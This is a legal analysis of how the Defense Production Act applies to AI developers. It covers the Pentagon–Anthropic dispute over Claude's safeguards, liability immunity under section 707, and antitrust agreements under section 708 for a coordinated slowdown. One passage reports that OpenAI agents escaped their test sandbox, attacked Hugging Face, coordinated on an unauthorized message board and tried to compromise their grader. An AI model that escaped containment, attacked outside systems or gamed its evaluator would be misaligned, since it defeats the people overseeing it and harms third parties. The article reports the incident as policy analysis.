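A defense consultant told Axios, in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, that Anthropic could argue that the Act speeds up the supply of commercially available products, while the military's Claude is custom-built for sensitive government work. This argument looks weak, because the Pentagon uses rated orders to buy military aircraft and ships, which aren't ordinary commercial products either.

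But priority wouldn't have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Anthropic wasn't making the military wait behind other customers. The Pentagon also gets Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, so any queue may have been for a partner's machines. And priority doesn't change the contract's terms, so the two limits would have stayed.

Such an order would have mattered more if Anthropic had tried to stop selling to the military altogether. The government could then have used its power to make a company accept a contract, and demanded a product Anthropic clearly makes on terms it had already agreed to. Courts have barely tested that power, but few cases for using it would be stronger, so a developer can't safely assume it is free to leave the defense market.

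### The same model without limits on its use

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits. In Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, those limits exist only in the contract. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the results. An order to drop the limits would have changed the contract without changing the model.

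The government would have said it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic would probably have replied that its limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. If so, it could have relied on Commerce's rule that a supplier may refuse an order for "an item not supplied".

The government's description seems more natural. A truck is still the same truck if the dealer deletes a contract clause about where the buyer may drive it. But software companies sell permission to use a program as well as the program itself, and many sell the same program under a cheap license for students and an expensive one for businesses. In that sense, a license to use Claude for anything lawful might be a different item.

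Anthropic could also have insisted on its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", the other ground for refusal that Rozenshtein quotes. The government might have argued that this phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, not what the buyer does afterward, and that Anthropic's terms weren't very regular, since it changed them for military customers and offered to drop most of what remained. But the two disputed limits were in every version of the military terms, so Anthropic could have replied that those, at least, were well established.

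If Commerce had set both grounds aside, Anthropic would have had to rely on the Act itself, which lets the government force a company to accept an order to secure priority. Anthropic could have argued that there was no priority to secure if no other customer was ahead of the Pentagon.

The government would have had a stronger textual argument under the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Read literally, this allows him to set the condition that the Pentagon may use Claude for any lawful purpose.

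Anthropic's best reply would have been that allocating something means dividing up a limited supply. During the Korean War, for example, aluminum that went to an aircraft factory couldn't also go to a maker of saucepans. But giving the Pentagon wider rights to use Claude takes nothing from any other customer, so there is no allocation for the president to attach conditions to. The reply would be weaker if the Pentagon also needed scarce computing power to run the model.

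Commerce's allocation rules would also have been an obstacle, because they require the burden to be spread equitably, and an order aimed at one company's contract terms could hardly do that. Hegseth would have needed Commerce to rewrite them. He could place a rated order himself, but only Commerce could issue an allocation order for software or a direction setting aside a supplier's right to refuse. With Trump on his side, these obstacles would probably have delayed him rather than stopped him.

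Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, one of the lawyers who analyzed Biden's reporting mandate, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. That seems right if a court looks only at the words "upon such conditions", but if it first asks what is being allocated, Anthropic has at least an even chance of winning.

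Other developers may find it harder to make Anthropic's argument. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI products in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. A company that has already sold its model for all lawful uses can't easily claim later that it doesn't supply such a model.

### A model retrained to remove its safeguards

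A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. This goes further than what Hegseth said at the meeting, as Anthropic's head of policy described it to the court. Claude's training makes it refuse some requests even if the contract allows them, so removing all the safeguards would mean changing the model.

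The government's best textual argument relies on the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. Officials could argue that Claude is a critical technology and that retraining it is a form of development. They could also argue that adjusting what Claude refuses is a service Anthropic already performs, because it makes special versions for the government. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to get the agency a model that suited its work.

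Anthropic would have a stronger case here than on the contract terms. It told the California court that it can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, and no one disputed this. An unrestricted Claude therefore wouldn't exist yet when the government ordered it. Anthropic's services to the government also never included making a model for the two uses the company had always ruled out.

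This raises the broader question of whether the Act lets the government make a company produce something new. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it does. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress wanted companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

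The government's best example is probably the ventilator contract with General Motors, which normally makes cars. But GM didn't fight that contract in court, so it is weak evidence of what the government can do to a company that refuses. Baker's argument also fits the major questions doctrine, under which a court might want clearer language in the statute before letting a president order a developer to create new AI models.

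The D.C. Circuit's September ruling could help either the government or Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat, the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The government could argue that if those restrictions endanger military operations, removing them is necessary for national defense. Anthropic could respond that because the restrictions are built into the model, a version without them is a different product.

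An order to retrain Claude would also have been hard to enforce. The priority power doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to stop Anthropic's researchers from resigning. A company complying under protest might do the work slowly or badly, and officials would have trouble telling whether a failure was deliberate. Retraining wouldn't have answered Amodei's technical objection either, because training a model to stop refusing to select targets doesn't make it better at telling soldiers from civilians.

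### Apple and the locked iPhones

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, which would in part have required Apple to write custom software. Apple refused. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York sided with the company and said the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

Rozenshtein considers this the closest analogy to forced retraining. In both disputes, the government wanted a company's engineers to undo a protection that the company had built on purpose and considered central to its product.

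The analogy has limits. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work but doesn't mention making companies produce things. The Defense Production Act does let the president compel companies, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position than the FBI. Anthropic was also a military supplier that built models for the government, while the FBI wanted help with phones that Apple had sold to the public. And the ruling came from a magistrate judge, so it doesn't bind other courts.

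The comparison is also much less useful for the contract terms. Anthropic could have deleted the two limits without writing a line of code.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

A developer decides what its model will and won't output, somewhat as an editor decides what to print. If these choices are speech, forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would make the company express values it rejects, which the First Amendment generally forbids.

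The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by recognizing that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. But several justices questioned how far the principle extends, and Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI training.

The First Amendment argument is probably stronger for some safeguards than for others. When Claude explains to a member of the public why it won't help with something, readers may take its words as Anthropic's view. But if a model running on a classified network declines to pick a target, there is no public audience, and the government would say that the refusal is just a feature of a machine. Courts don't usually treat safety features, such as the brakes on a truck, as expressions of the manufacturer's opinion. Anthropic could reply that the First Amendment also protects people from having to write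 things they object to, even if nobody else reads them.

Anthropic won on free speech grounds. Lin ruled that its public and private statements about its limits were protected, and that the government had retaliated against the company for them. But her ruling doesn't settle the matter, because she didn't rule that training Claude is speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech claim altogether, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

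Lin's reasoning could still help a developer that receives an order under the Act. If officials publicly attacked the company's ideology in the week before the order, the company can argue that the order is a punishment. The government would then have to show that it would have issued the same order if the company had not spoken out. That would be easier to show for an order to supply a model the military was already using than for a ban on buying that model.

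### Why threaten an order and not issue it?

Rozenshtein wrote the day after the ultimatum that "Hegseth doesn't need to win in court" and only needed Anthropic to take the threat seriously enough to give in. Baker makes the more general point that the government can sometimes get results by having a possible legal power, without using it.

Legal uncertainty makes this kind of threat more effective. A company's executives can't be sure that a court would block an order, and willfully disobeying one is a crime that can carry a prison sentence. The government risks very little by making the threat, because it doesn't have to say which power it would use or write down exactly what it wants, and a company has trouble suing over an order that doesn't exist yet. Issuing an order is riskier, because if the government lost in court, every other developer would know they could refuse too.

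The threat failed, however, since Amodei refused within two days. It may have influenced other developers, but there is little evidence that it did. Most of the leading ones had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth met Amodei, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. They also had commercial reasons to want military contracts.

The supply-chain-risk designation was probably a greater threat to Anthropic's business than an order to supply Claude, under which the government would still have paid the company. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

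### A risk and a necessity

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. To designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he had to say that Claude was too dangerous for the military's sensitive systems. An order under the Act would have put Claude into those systems, on the ground that national defense required it. Lin treated this as evidence that the government didn't believe Anthropic was a danger. She also cited an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

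The two positions aren't strictly incompatible. A military can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, and that dependence makes the distrust worrying. The Act also doesn't require a supplier to be indispensable. The president only has to consider a contract "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, and the Pentagon places rated orders every day for parts it could get elsewhere.

The Pentagon's stated fear makes the contradiction harder to explain away. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said. If that was the danger, compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without limits would not have removed it. Forcing the company to train a new model would have made it worse, because a company angry about the order would have had another chance to hide something in the product.

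Officials also disagreed about how much they needed Claude. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official told Axios before the meeting, when Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems. Hegseth told Amodei he had plenty of other suppliers, and Trump wrote three days later that the government didn't need Anthropic at all. By September, the Pentagon was on course to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months, it needed Claude mainly for the transition, which Anthropic had offered to support.

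### Criticism from both parties

Some Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement "overreach". Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth, who serves a Republican president, then threatened the same industry with a far more coercive power. A Republican who thought Biden had no authority to ask Anthropic about its safety tests would struggle to explain why Hegseth could order the company to remove its safeguards.

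Much of the later criticism has been about the supply-chain-risk designation rather than the Act. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced the designation before finding reasons for it. The best-known signatories, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, served under Biden. Republican presidents appointed both the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, and the two judges who ruled against Anthropic.

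The former officials also warned that developers would have less reason to build safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked. Using the Act to remove safeguards would create a similar problem. A developer that never makes an unrestricted model can at least say that it doesn't supply one, but it may see little point in paying for safeguards that the government can order it to remove.

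## Does obeying an order protect a company from being sued or fined?

If Anthropic had given in and supplied Claude without limits, and a mistake by the model had then killed or injured someone, the victims might well have sued Anthropic. Section 707 of the Act gives a company a defense when obeying an order leads to a lawsuit or fine. The defense works well against claims by customers whose orders the company delays to serve the government. It has mostly failed against claims by people who say the company's product injured them, although a federal judge recently took a broader view of the defense.

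### The words of section 707

Under Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4557), no person "shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for any act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with" an official rule or order under the Act.

*Damages* are money a court orders a company to pay someone it has harmed, and *penalties* include government fines. Neither word covers an injunction, so a court could presumably still order the company to stop what it is doing. The section also doesn't protect against antitrust claims, which the Act handles separately.

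The words "directly or indirectly" extend the defense to companies that never received an order. The 1950 version covered a person's acts resulting from "his compliance", and Congress deleted "his" in 1952. A Senate committee explained that a contractor should have the defense if an order stopped its supplier from delivering parts. Similarly, if a cloud company takes chips from a developer to fill a rated order, the developer could use section 707 as a defense if its own customers sued.

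The main difficulty is the word "compliance." A company has to show that it did the harmful thing because it was obeying the order. It isn't enough that the harm happened while the company was obeying.

The defense applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. An executive who doubts that an order is legal can therefore obey it, challenge it in court and still have a defense against claims from customers who lost out in the meantime. Haynes Boone points out that the protection also remains in force if most of the Act's powers lapse.

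### Late airplanes

Between 1965 and 1968, Eastern Air Lines agreed to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars. Ninety of them arrived late, by a total of 7,426 days. Eastern sued and won about $24.6 million.

The manufacturer, which had become McDonnell Douglas after a merger, blamed the Vietnam War. Its suppliers of engines and landing gear had put military work first, often without a formal order. Airliners and military aircraft both had DO ratings, so neither had priority over the other. In late 1965 the Pentagon asked that airliners lose their rating. The industry objected, and the Pentagon backed down on the understanding that manufacturers would put particular military orders first when asked. Officials told companies that a formal directive would follow if they resisted.

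In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, the trial judge told the jury that only formal orders could excuse a delay. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in 1976. Judge Ainsworth held that section 707 also covered the government's informal policy. He reasoned that a polite request could be an "order" if the government had the power to compel and was plainly prepared to use it. Otherwise, a company that cooperated at once would be worse off than one that waited for a threat.

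McDonnell Douglas still had to face a new trial, because section 707 excused only the delays that the government's policy had caused. Eastern blamed many of the delays on bad management, and some evidence supported that too.

The ruling would help a developer that got a phone call instead of a written order. If an official asked it to run the Pentagon's requests ahead of a bank's, and made clear that a rated order would follow a refusal, the developer would have a good defense against a lawsuit by the bank.

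### Agent Orange

From 1964 to 1968, the government used the Act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed over Vietnam. The military set the formula and told manufacturers how to mark the drums. One company, Wm. T. Thompson, at first declined to bid, but the government compelled it to produce the herbicide, according to a 1994 appeals court opinion on Justia.

Veterans later sued nine manufacturers, alleging that dioxin, a toxic byproduct, had made them ill. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the companies settled for $180 million. Thompson's share was about $3.1 million, and Hercules's was about $18.8 million.

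The companies had tried to use section 707 as a defense, but Judge Jack Weinstein rejected it when he approved the settlement. He found "no logical connection" between the government's power to compel production and the risk that a product would injure people. He also thought Congress would have been explicit if it had meant to change injury law so much.

Hercules and Thompson then asked the government to reimburse them. Thompson argued that section 707 implied a promise to cover its losses. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–2 in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), holding that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". Immunity is a defense a company can raise when sued, while indemnity is someone else's promise to pay if the company loses or settles. A company that settles gives up its chance to prove the defense, and it can't use section 707 to recover the settlement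 from the government.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, would have let the companies try to prove that the government had implicitly accepted the risk. The companies alleged that the government knew more than they did about the dangers of Agent Orange. If that was true, the companies could hardly have negotiated a price that covered those dangers.

A developer with a rated order would also find it hard to raise its price to cover the risk. Section 707 bars companies from charging more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, or imposing different terms on them. A developer that wanted the government to cover its losses would need an express agreement under some other law. The court noted that Congress had passed several laws allowing such agreements for certain kinds of contractors.

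The manufacturers had a better defense outside the Act. Nearly 300 veterans and relatives refused the settlement and continued their lawsuits, and an appeals court ruled against them under the *government contractor defense*. This defense protects a company that builds a product to the government's specifications, as long as the company warns the government about any dangers known to the company but not to the government.

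The history of dioxin also shows why "compliance" is hard to prove. The government's orders specified the herbicides in Agent Orange but didn't mention dioxin, and each manufacturer could choose its own production method. Hercules learned of the health risks in 1965 and changed its method. From 1966 to 1970, its product had no measurable dioxin. If one company could fill the order without dioxin, another would struggle to argue that the order had made it produce some. (The courts that heard these cases never found adequate proof that Agent Orange had caused the veterans' illnesses.)

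### Does the defense cover injuries at all?

The Supreme Court didn't decide how far section 707 reaches. The appeals court in the Hercules case had ruled that the section protects a company only from claims by customers whose orders the government displaces. The U.S. Department of Justice defended that reading in its 1995 brief, arguing that section 707 exists because the priority power can force a company to break its contracts. The department warned that on Thompson's reading, a company could escape liability for breaking almost any law while filling a government order. An appeals court had already refused to let Hercules use section 707 against a claim under federal environmental law.

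The history of the wording supports both a broad and a narrow reading of the protection. The equivalent provision in the Second War Powers Act of 1942 covered only "default under any contract or order". Congress left those words out in 1950, which suggests it wanted broader protection, but the committee reports don't explain the change. In 1952, the Senate committee described the section as protecting people from liability "under contract or otherwise". But all the committee's examples, at least as the department's brief presents them, were about disrupted business.

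The question came up again in 2026 over an oil pipeline. Sable Offshore operates an oil field off Santa Barbara, and California's laws and a 2020 *consent decree* (a settlement that a court enforces) were keeping it from restarting its pipeline. In an opinion of 3 March, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) concluded that an order under the Act could override state laws and displace sanctions for violating a consent decree. Ten days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed Sable to restore operations (U.S. Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit*, 2026). California asked a court to block the order, arguing that Wright had unlawfully told the company to defy state regulators (Bloomberg Law, *California Seeks to Block Energy Department Sable Restart Order*, 2026).

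Judge Stephen Wilson ruled that Sable could rely on the order and changed the consent decree as the administration had asked, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the offshore oil industry. Wilson also wrote that the text of section 707 does not exclude injury claims, and that he disagreed with the appeals court in the Hercules case if it meant that the section never applies to them. Morgan Lewis' *Feds gain ground in energy permit turf war with states* describes "tension" between his view of the Act's scope and the apparently narrower view of another judge, Gee.

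Wilson is right that the words "any act" aren't limited to broken contracts. But more court decisions support the narrower reading, and Weinstein makes a strong point that Congress rarely rewrites injury law by implication. A sensible compromise would protect a company when the order required the act that caused the harm. Sable might then have a defense against claims that it shouldn't have restarted the pipeline, but not against claims that it caused a spill by maintaining the pipeline badly.

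### The meatpacking order

By late April 2020, COVID-19 had spread through many American meat plants, and some of the largest had closed. On 28 April, Trump signed Executive Order 13917. It had four main parts:

- Trump found that meat and poultry met the Act's conditions for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market.
- He gave the Secretary of Agriculture the Title I powers over the food supply during the emergency. (The secretary already had most of them under Obama's 2012 order.)
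- He told the secretary to take "all appropriate action" to ensure that meat and poultry processors kept operating, consistent with federal guidance on protecting workers from the virus.
- He told the secretary to set national priorities for whatever meat production needed, and to issue any further orders and rules necessary.

Trump had said beforehand that the order would solve the companies' liability problems. But it didn't mention section 707, and it only directed an official to use his powers, so it contained no instruction for a company to comply with.

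Families of workers who died of COVID-19 sued Tyson Foods in state courts in Iowa and Texas, claiming that it failed to protect its employees. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under a law that covers companies acting at the direction of federal officers. It argued that the federal government had directed it to keep its plants running and that the Act gave it a federal defense.

Two appeals courts rejected Tyson's attempts to move workers' COVID-19 lawsuits to federal court, the Eighth Circuit in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and the Fifth Circuit in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). Federal officials had urged Tyson to stay open, but the judges didn't think this amounted to directing its work. Tyson's argument was also weaker in *Buljic*, the Iowa case, because the workers had caught the virus before Trump signed the order.

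These rulings decided which courts would hear the cases, not whether section 707 would defeat them, but they suggest that Tyson would have had trouble using the section as a defense. The families sued over inadequate protection from the virus, and nobody in the government had told Tyson to leave its workers unprotected. Trump's order in fact referred to the guidance on protecting them.

Informal pressure was enough for McDonnell Douglas because officials had asked the aircraft suppliers to put particular military orders first, and doing so made the airliners late. An executive order didn't help Tyson because the company could have kept its plants open and still protected its workers better.

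In February 2026, Trump signed an order on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, that was much more explicit about liability. The text in the Federal Register "confers all immunity provided for in section 707" and states that producers are "required to comply". The New Lede's *Trump enrages MAHA with order granting “immunity” to glyphosate pesticide production* (2026) reports that critics saw the order as a gift to pesticide companies.

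The glyphosate order avoids one of the problems Tyson faced, because it is addressed to the companies. But a president can't grant more immunity than section 707 provides, so the order's immunity clause doesn't settle whether the section covers injuries. A producer would also have to identify what the order made it do, and an instruction to keep making a weedkiller doesn't obviously require it to leave a warning off the label.

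### Hypothetical: an order to deploy a model early

Suppose a developer plans to spend twelve weeks testing a new model. The Department of Energy places a rated order that requires delivery in four weeks, so that power companies can use the model to detect cyberattacks. The developer cuts its testing short and delivers on time. Two weeks later, the model mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack and disconnects a substation. A warehouse loses power as a result, and $20 million of frozen food spoils.

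The warehouse sues the developer for negligence. The state fines the developer for deploying the model without publishing the safety report that state law requires. A bank sues for breach of contract because the developer moved chips from the bank's service to fill the government's order.

| Claim | If section 707 covers only displaced customers | If it also covers other harm caused by compliance |
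|---|---|---|
| The bank's contract claim | Stopped | Stopped |
| Negligence in deploying the model too early | Not stopped | Stopped if the order left no time for the tests that mattered |
| State fine for the missing report | Not stopped | Probably not stopped, unless the order prevented the report |
| Negligence in the developer's own design | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The bank's claim is the easiest to defeat, as long as the developer really needed those chips for the rated order.

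In the negligence suit, the warehouse would argue that the developer chose to skip the tests. It could say that the developer should have rejected the four-week date and offered twelve weeks, as Commerce's rules require when a supplier can't deliver on time. The developer would reply that it could deliver in four weeks, though without full testing, and that the rules don't clearly let a supplier refuse for that reason. The developer's case would be much stronger if it had told the department in writing which tests it would miss and the department had insisted on the date anyway. A written warning would also help with the government contractor defense, but the developer would still have to show that it had followed government specifications.

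The developer would also have to prove that the deadline caused the loss. If the full twelve weeks of testing wouldn't have caught the fault, the substation would have failed anyway, only later. The developer would have to argue that its tests were good enough to find the fault, and explain why it released the model without them.

The state's fine is a penalty, so on a broad reading section 707 could cover it. But the developer could have both delivered the model and published the report, even if it had to disclose in the report that some tests were unfinished. The answer might change if the department had classified the project or told the developer not to publish anything. The developer could then also argue, as the Department of Justice did in its Sable opinion, that a federal order overrides a conflicting state law. If this separate defense succeeds, the state law doesn't apply, whereas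 section 707 only stops the state from collecting the fine.

Finally, suppose an investigation finds that the model could disconnect a substation only because the developer had let it act without asking a human operator. The government had ordered a system to detect attacks, and the developer added the automatic response on its own. The government hadn't ordered the dangerous feature, just as it hadn't ordered the dioxin in Agent Orange, so section 707 would be very unlikely to protect the developer. If the department had specified the automatic response in writing, the developer could argue on a broad reading of section 707 that the loss resulted from compliance, and it would also have a better chance with the government contractor defense.

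## Can the Act help AI companies cooperate or slow down?

The Act's protection against antitrust claims comes from section 708, not section 707. Section 708 lets the government sponsor an agreement between competitors and gives them a defense if someone later sues them for colluding. Rival AI developers could in principle use it to share safety tests or slow down together, although nobody appears to have tried. A president could also use the Act's compulsory powers to slow developers down without their consent, but the legal basis for that is much weaker.

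### How a voluntary agreement works

The U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

1. The president finds that there may be "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can then consult companies himself or delegate the job to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. That official must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
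3. The official chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, with the Justice Department and the FTC present. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. Anyone interested may attend unless the discussion involves matters such as military or trade secrets.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must also find that the same purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through a less anticompetitive agreement or without one.
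5. The agreement lasts five years and is renewable. A federal employee attends the companies' meetings, and both the sponsoring official and the Attorney General report to Congress every year.

Companies can also adopt *plans of action*, which spell out how they will carry out the agreement and need the same approvals.

In return, the companies get a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law. A company using the defense must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the scope of the agreement. The government must also have "actively supervised" the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The government can end the agreement at any time, and the defense doesn't cover anything the companies do together after that.

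Section 708 also offers a narrower defense against contract claims. It applies when a developer breaks a contract mainly because of something it did under the agreement during an emergency, though the developer must still limit the customer's losses as far as possible.

The original, far simpler version gave immunity for any act or omission that the president requested under a voluntary agreement, according to the law firm White & Case (2020). Congress added most of the present safeguards in 1975. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, complains that the result reads as if lawyers had tried to make it "so confusing and unclear as to deter its use".

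### Masks, uranium and missiles

The best-documented uses of section 708 are recent. Baker found no apparent record of anyone using it between 1950 and the pandemic, but there were some early agreements. Notes in the U.S. Code mention production pools for small businesses that the government approved before August 1953.

On 17 August 2020, FEMA sponsored an agreement that let companies coordinate how they made and distributed protective equipment, vaccines and other medical supplies. Only activities that FEMA approved had protection from antitrust law. The meetings were supposed to be public unless companies would have to reveal confidential information, and by April 2021 FEMA's administrator had used that exception to close them.

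The second Trump administration has used the section twice, according to Mondaq. In the first case, the Department of Energy brought together companies that mine, enrich and recycle nuclear fuel to plan new capacity together. The Justice Department approved an updated version of the group's voluntary agreement in April 2026, as it announced in *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*.

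The second case is munitions. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that on 11 June 2026, Trump found that a direct threat to national defense might exist, citing "limited production capacity, fragile supply chains, long-lead dependencies, and related production bottlenecks". He let the Defense Secretary seek agreements with weapons makers that would allow them to share information about shortages. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, as saying companies would be able to "communicate and work together, essentially collude".

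Section 708 is slow even in an emergency. On 27 March 2020, Trump delegated the power to seek pandemic agreements, but FEMA's agreement came almost five months later. If an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure, the president can personally waive the ten-day consultation in step 2, but the Attorney General must still make the finding in step 4.

### What the developers asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

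In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day. Amodei proposed three steps:

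- Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. A model that could break into computer systems, for example, might have to pass certain tests before its developer trained or released it further. Developers might also limit training compute or the use of AI to build better AI.
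- Other countries, including undemocratic ones, would eventually join, with inspections to check that everyone complied.

The idea of a joint slowdown predates the Hugging Face attack. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause.

The second step, unlike the first, needs an agreement between competitors. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

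### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but they treat a few kinds as illegal without any weighing, including plain agreements to restrict output. A pact among AI companies to train fewer or smaller models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

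A good motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification probably wouldn't save an agreement that a court saw as nothing more than a limit on output.

Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence pourrait les rattraper*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety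 protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

Officials mostly think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's top lobbyist also said the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which it had been doing for several weeks. But a policy statement about sharing threat data doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model.

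Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed the idea of official guidance. However, Just Security notes that the Justice Department and the FTC often take months to review a proposed collaboration, and that they withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024. An official letter also doesn't stop a customer or competitor from suing. Section 708 provides a defense against those lawsuits too.

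### What section 708 could cover

Bullock and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research and agree on common standards. They thought it could also support an agreement to pause, or on how quickly to increase the size of training runs. They saw this as a possible voluntary substitute for licensing. But Mondaq's October 2026 list of the administration's uses doesn't include AI, and the companies reportedly asked for a new exemption or waiver.

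| Agreement | How much it needs section 708 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety tests and warnings | Little | Officials say it is already legal |
| Set common security standards | Some, especially if the standards delay releases | Large developers could write rules that shut out small ones |
| Pause training or limit its pace | A great deal | The Attorney General must find that nothing less restrictive would work |
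| Pool chips and research to go faster | Some | It could leave the country with fewer independent developers |

Shared testing is the easiest of these to justify but may be hard to get approved. If developers can already test together legally, the Attorney General would struggle to find that the government can't achieve its purpose without a special agreement. He could still say the agreement is needed because developers hold back for fear of lawsuits.

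Section 708 requires the participants in an agreement on common standards to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or a segment of it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three leading developers might count as representative of frontier AI, but an agreement that also affected smaller companies should include some of those companies.

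To qualify under section 708, a pause must first help "provide for the national defense". Before 2009, the section tied agreements to preparedness programs and to expanding productive capacity beyond what civilians needed, a test a pause could hardly have met. Congress then replaced those words with "national defense", though the section's heading still refers to expanding production. Since the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, the government could now argue that a pause would give developers time to stop their agents from attacking power grids or hospitals. Opponents would say that slowing American developers while Chinese ones continue does national defense more harm than good.

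The Attorney General's finding would be at least as difficult. Developers could test more carefully on their own or invite outside evaluators, and neither would restrict competition. The best argument for a joint pause is that any developer slowing down alone loses ground to the others, so none will do enough on its own.

An agreement based on test results would probably have a better chance than a fixed pause. Suppose four developers agree not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards. Each developer still chooses what to build and how fast to fix it, and can release a model as soon as it passes. If the four also agreed on a price for the delayed models, section 708 wouldn't protect the agreement on price.

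Even an approved agreement would have gaps:

- It is voluntary, so a developer could refuse to join.
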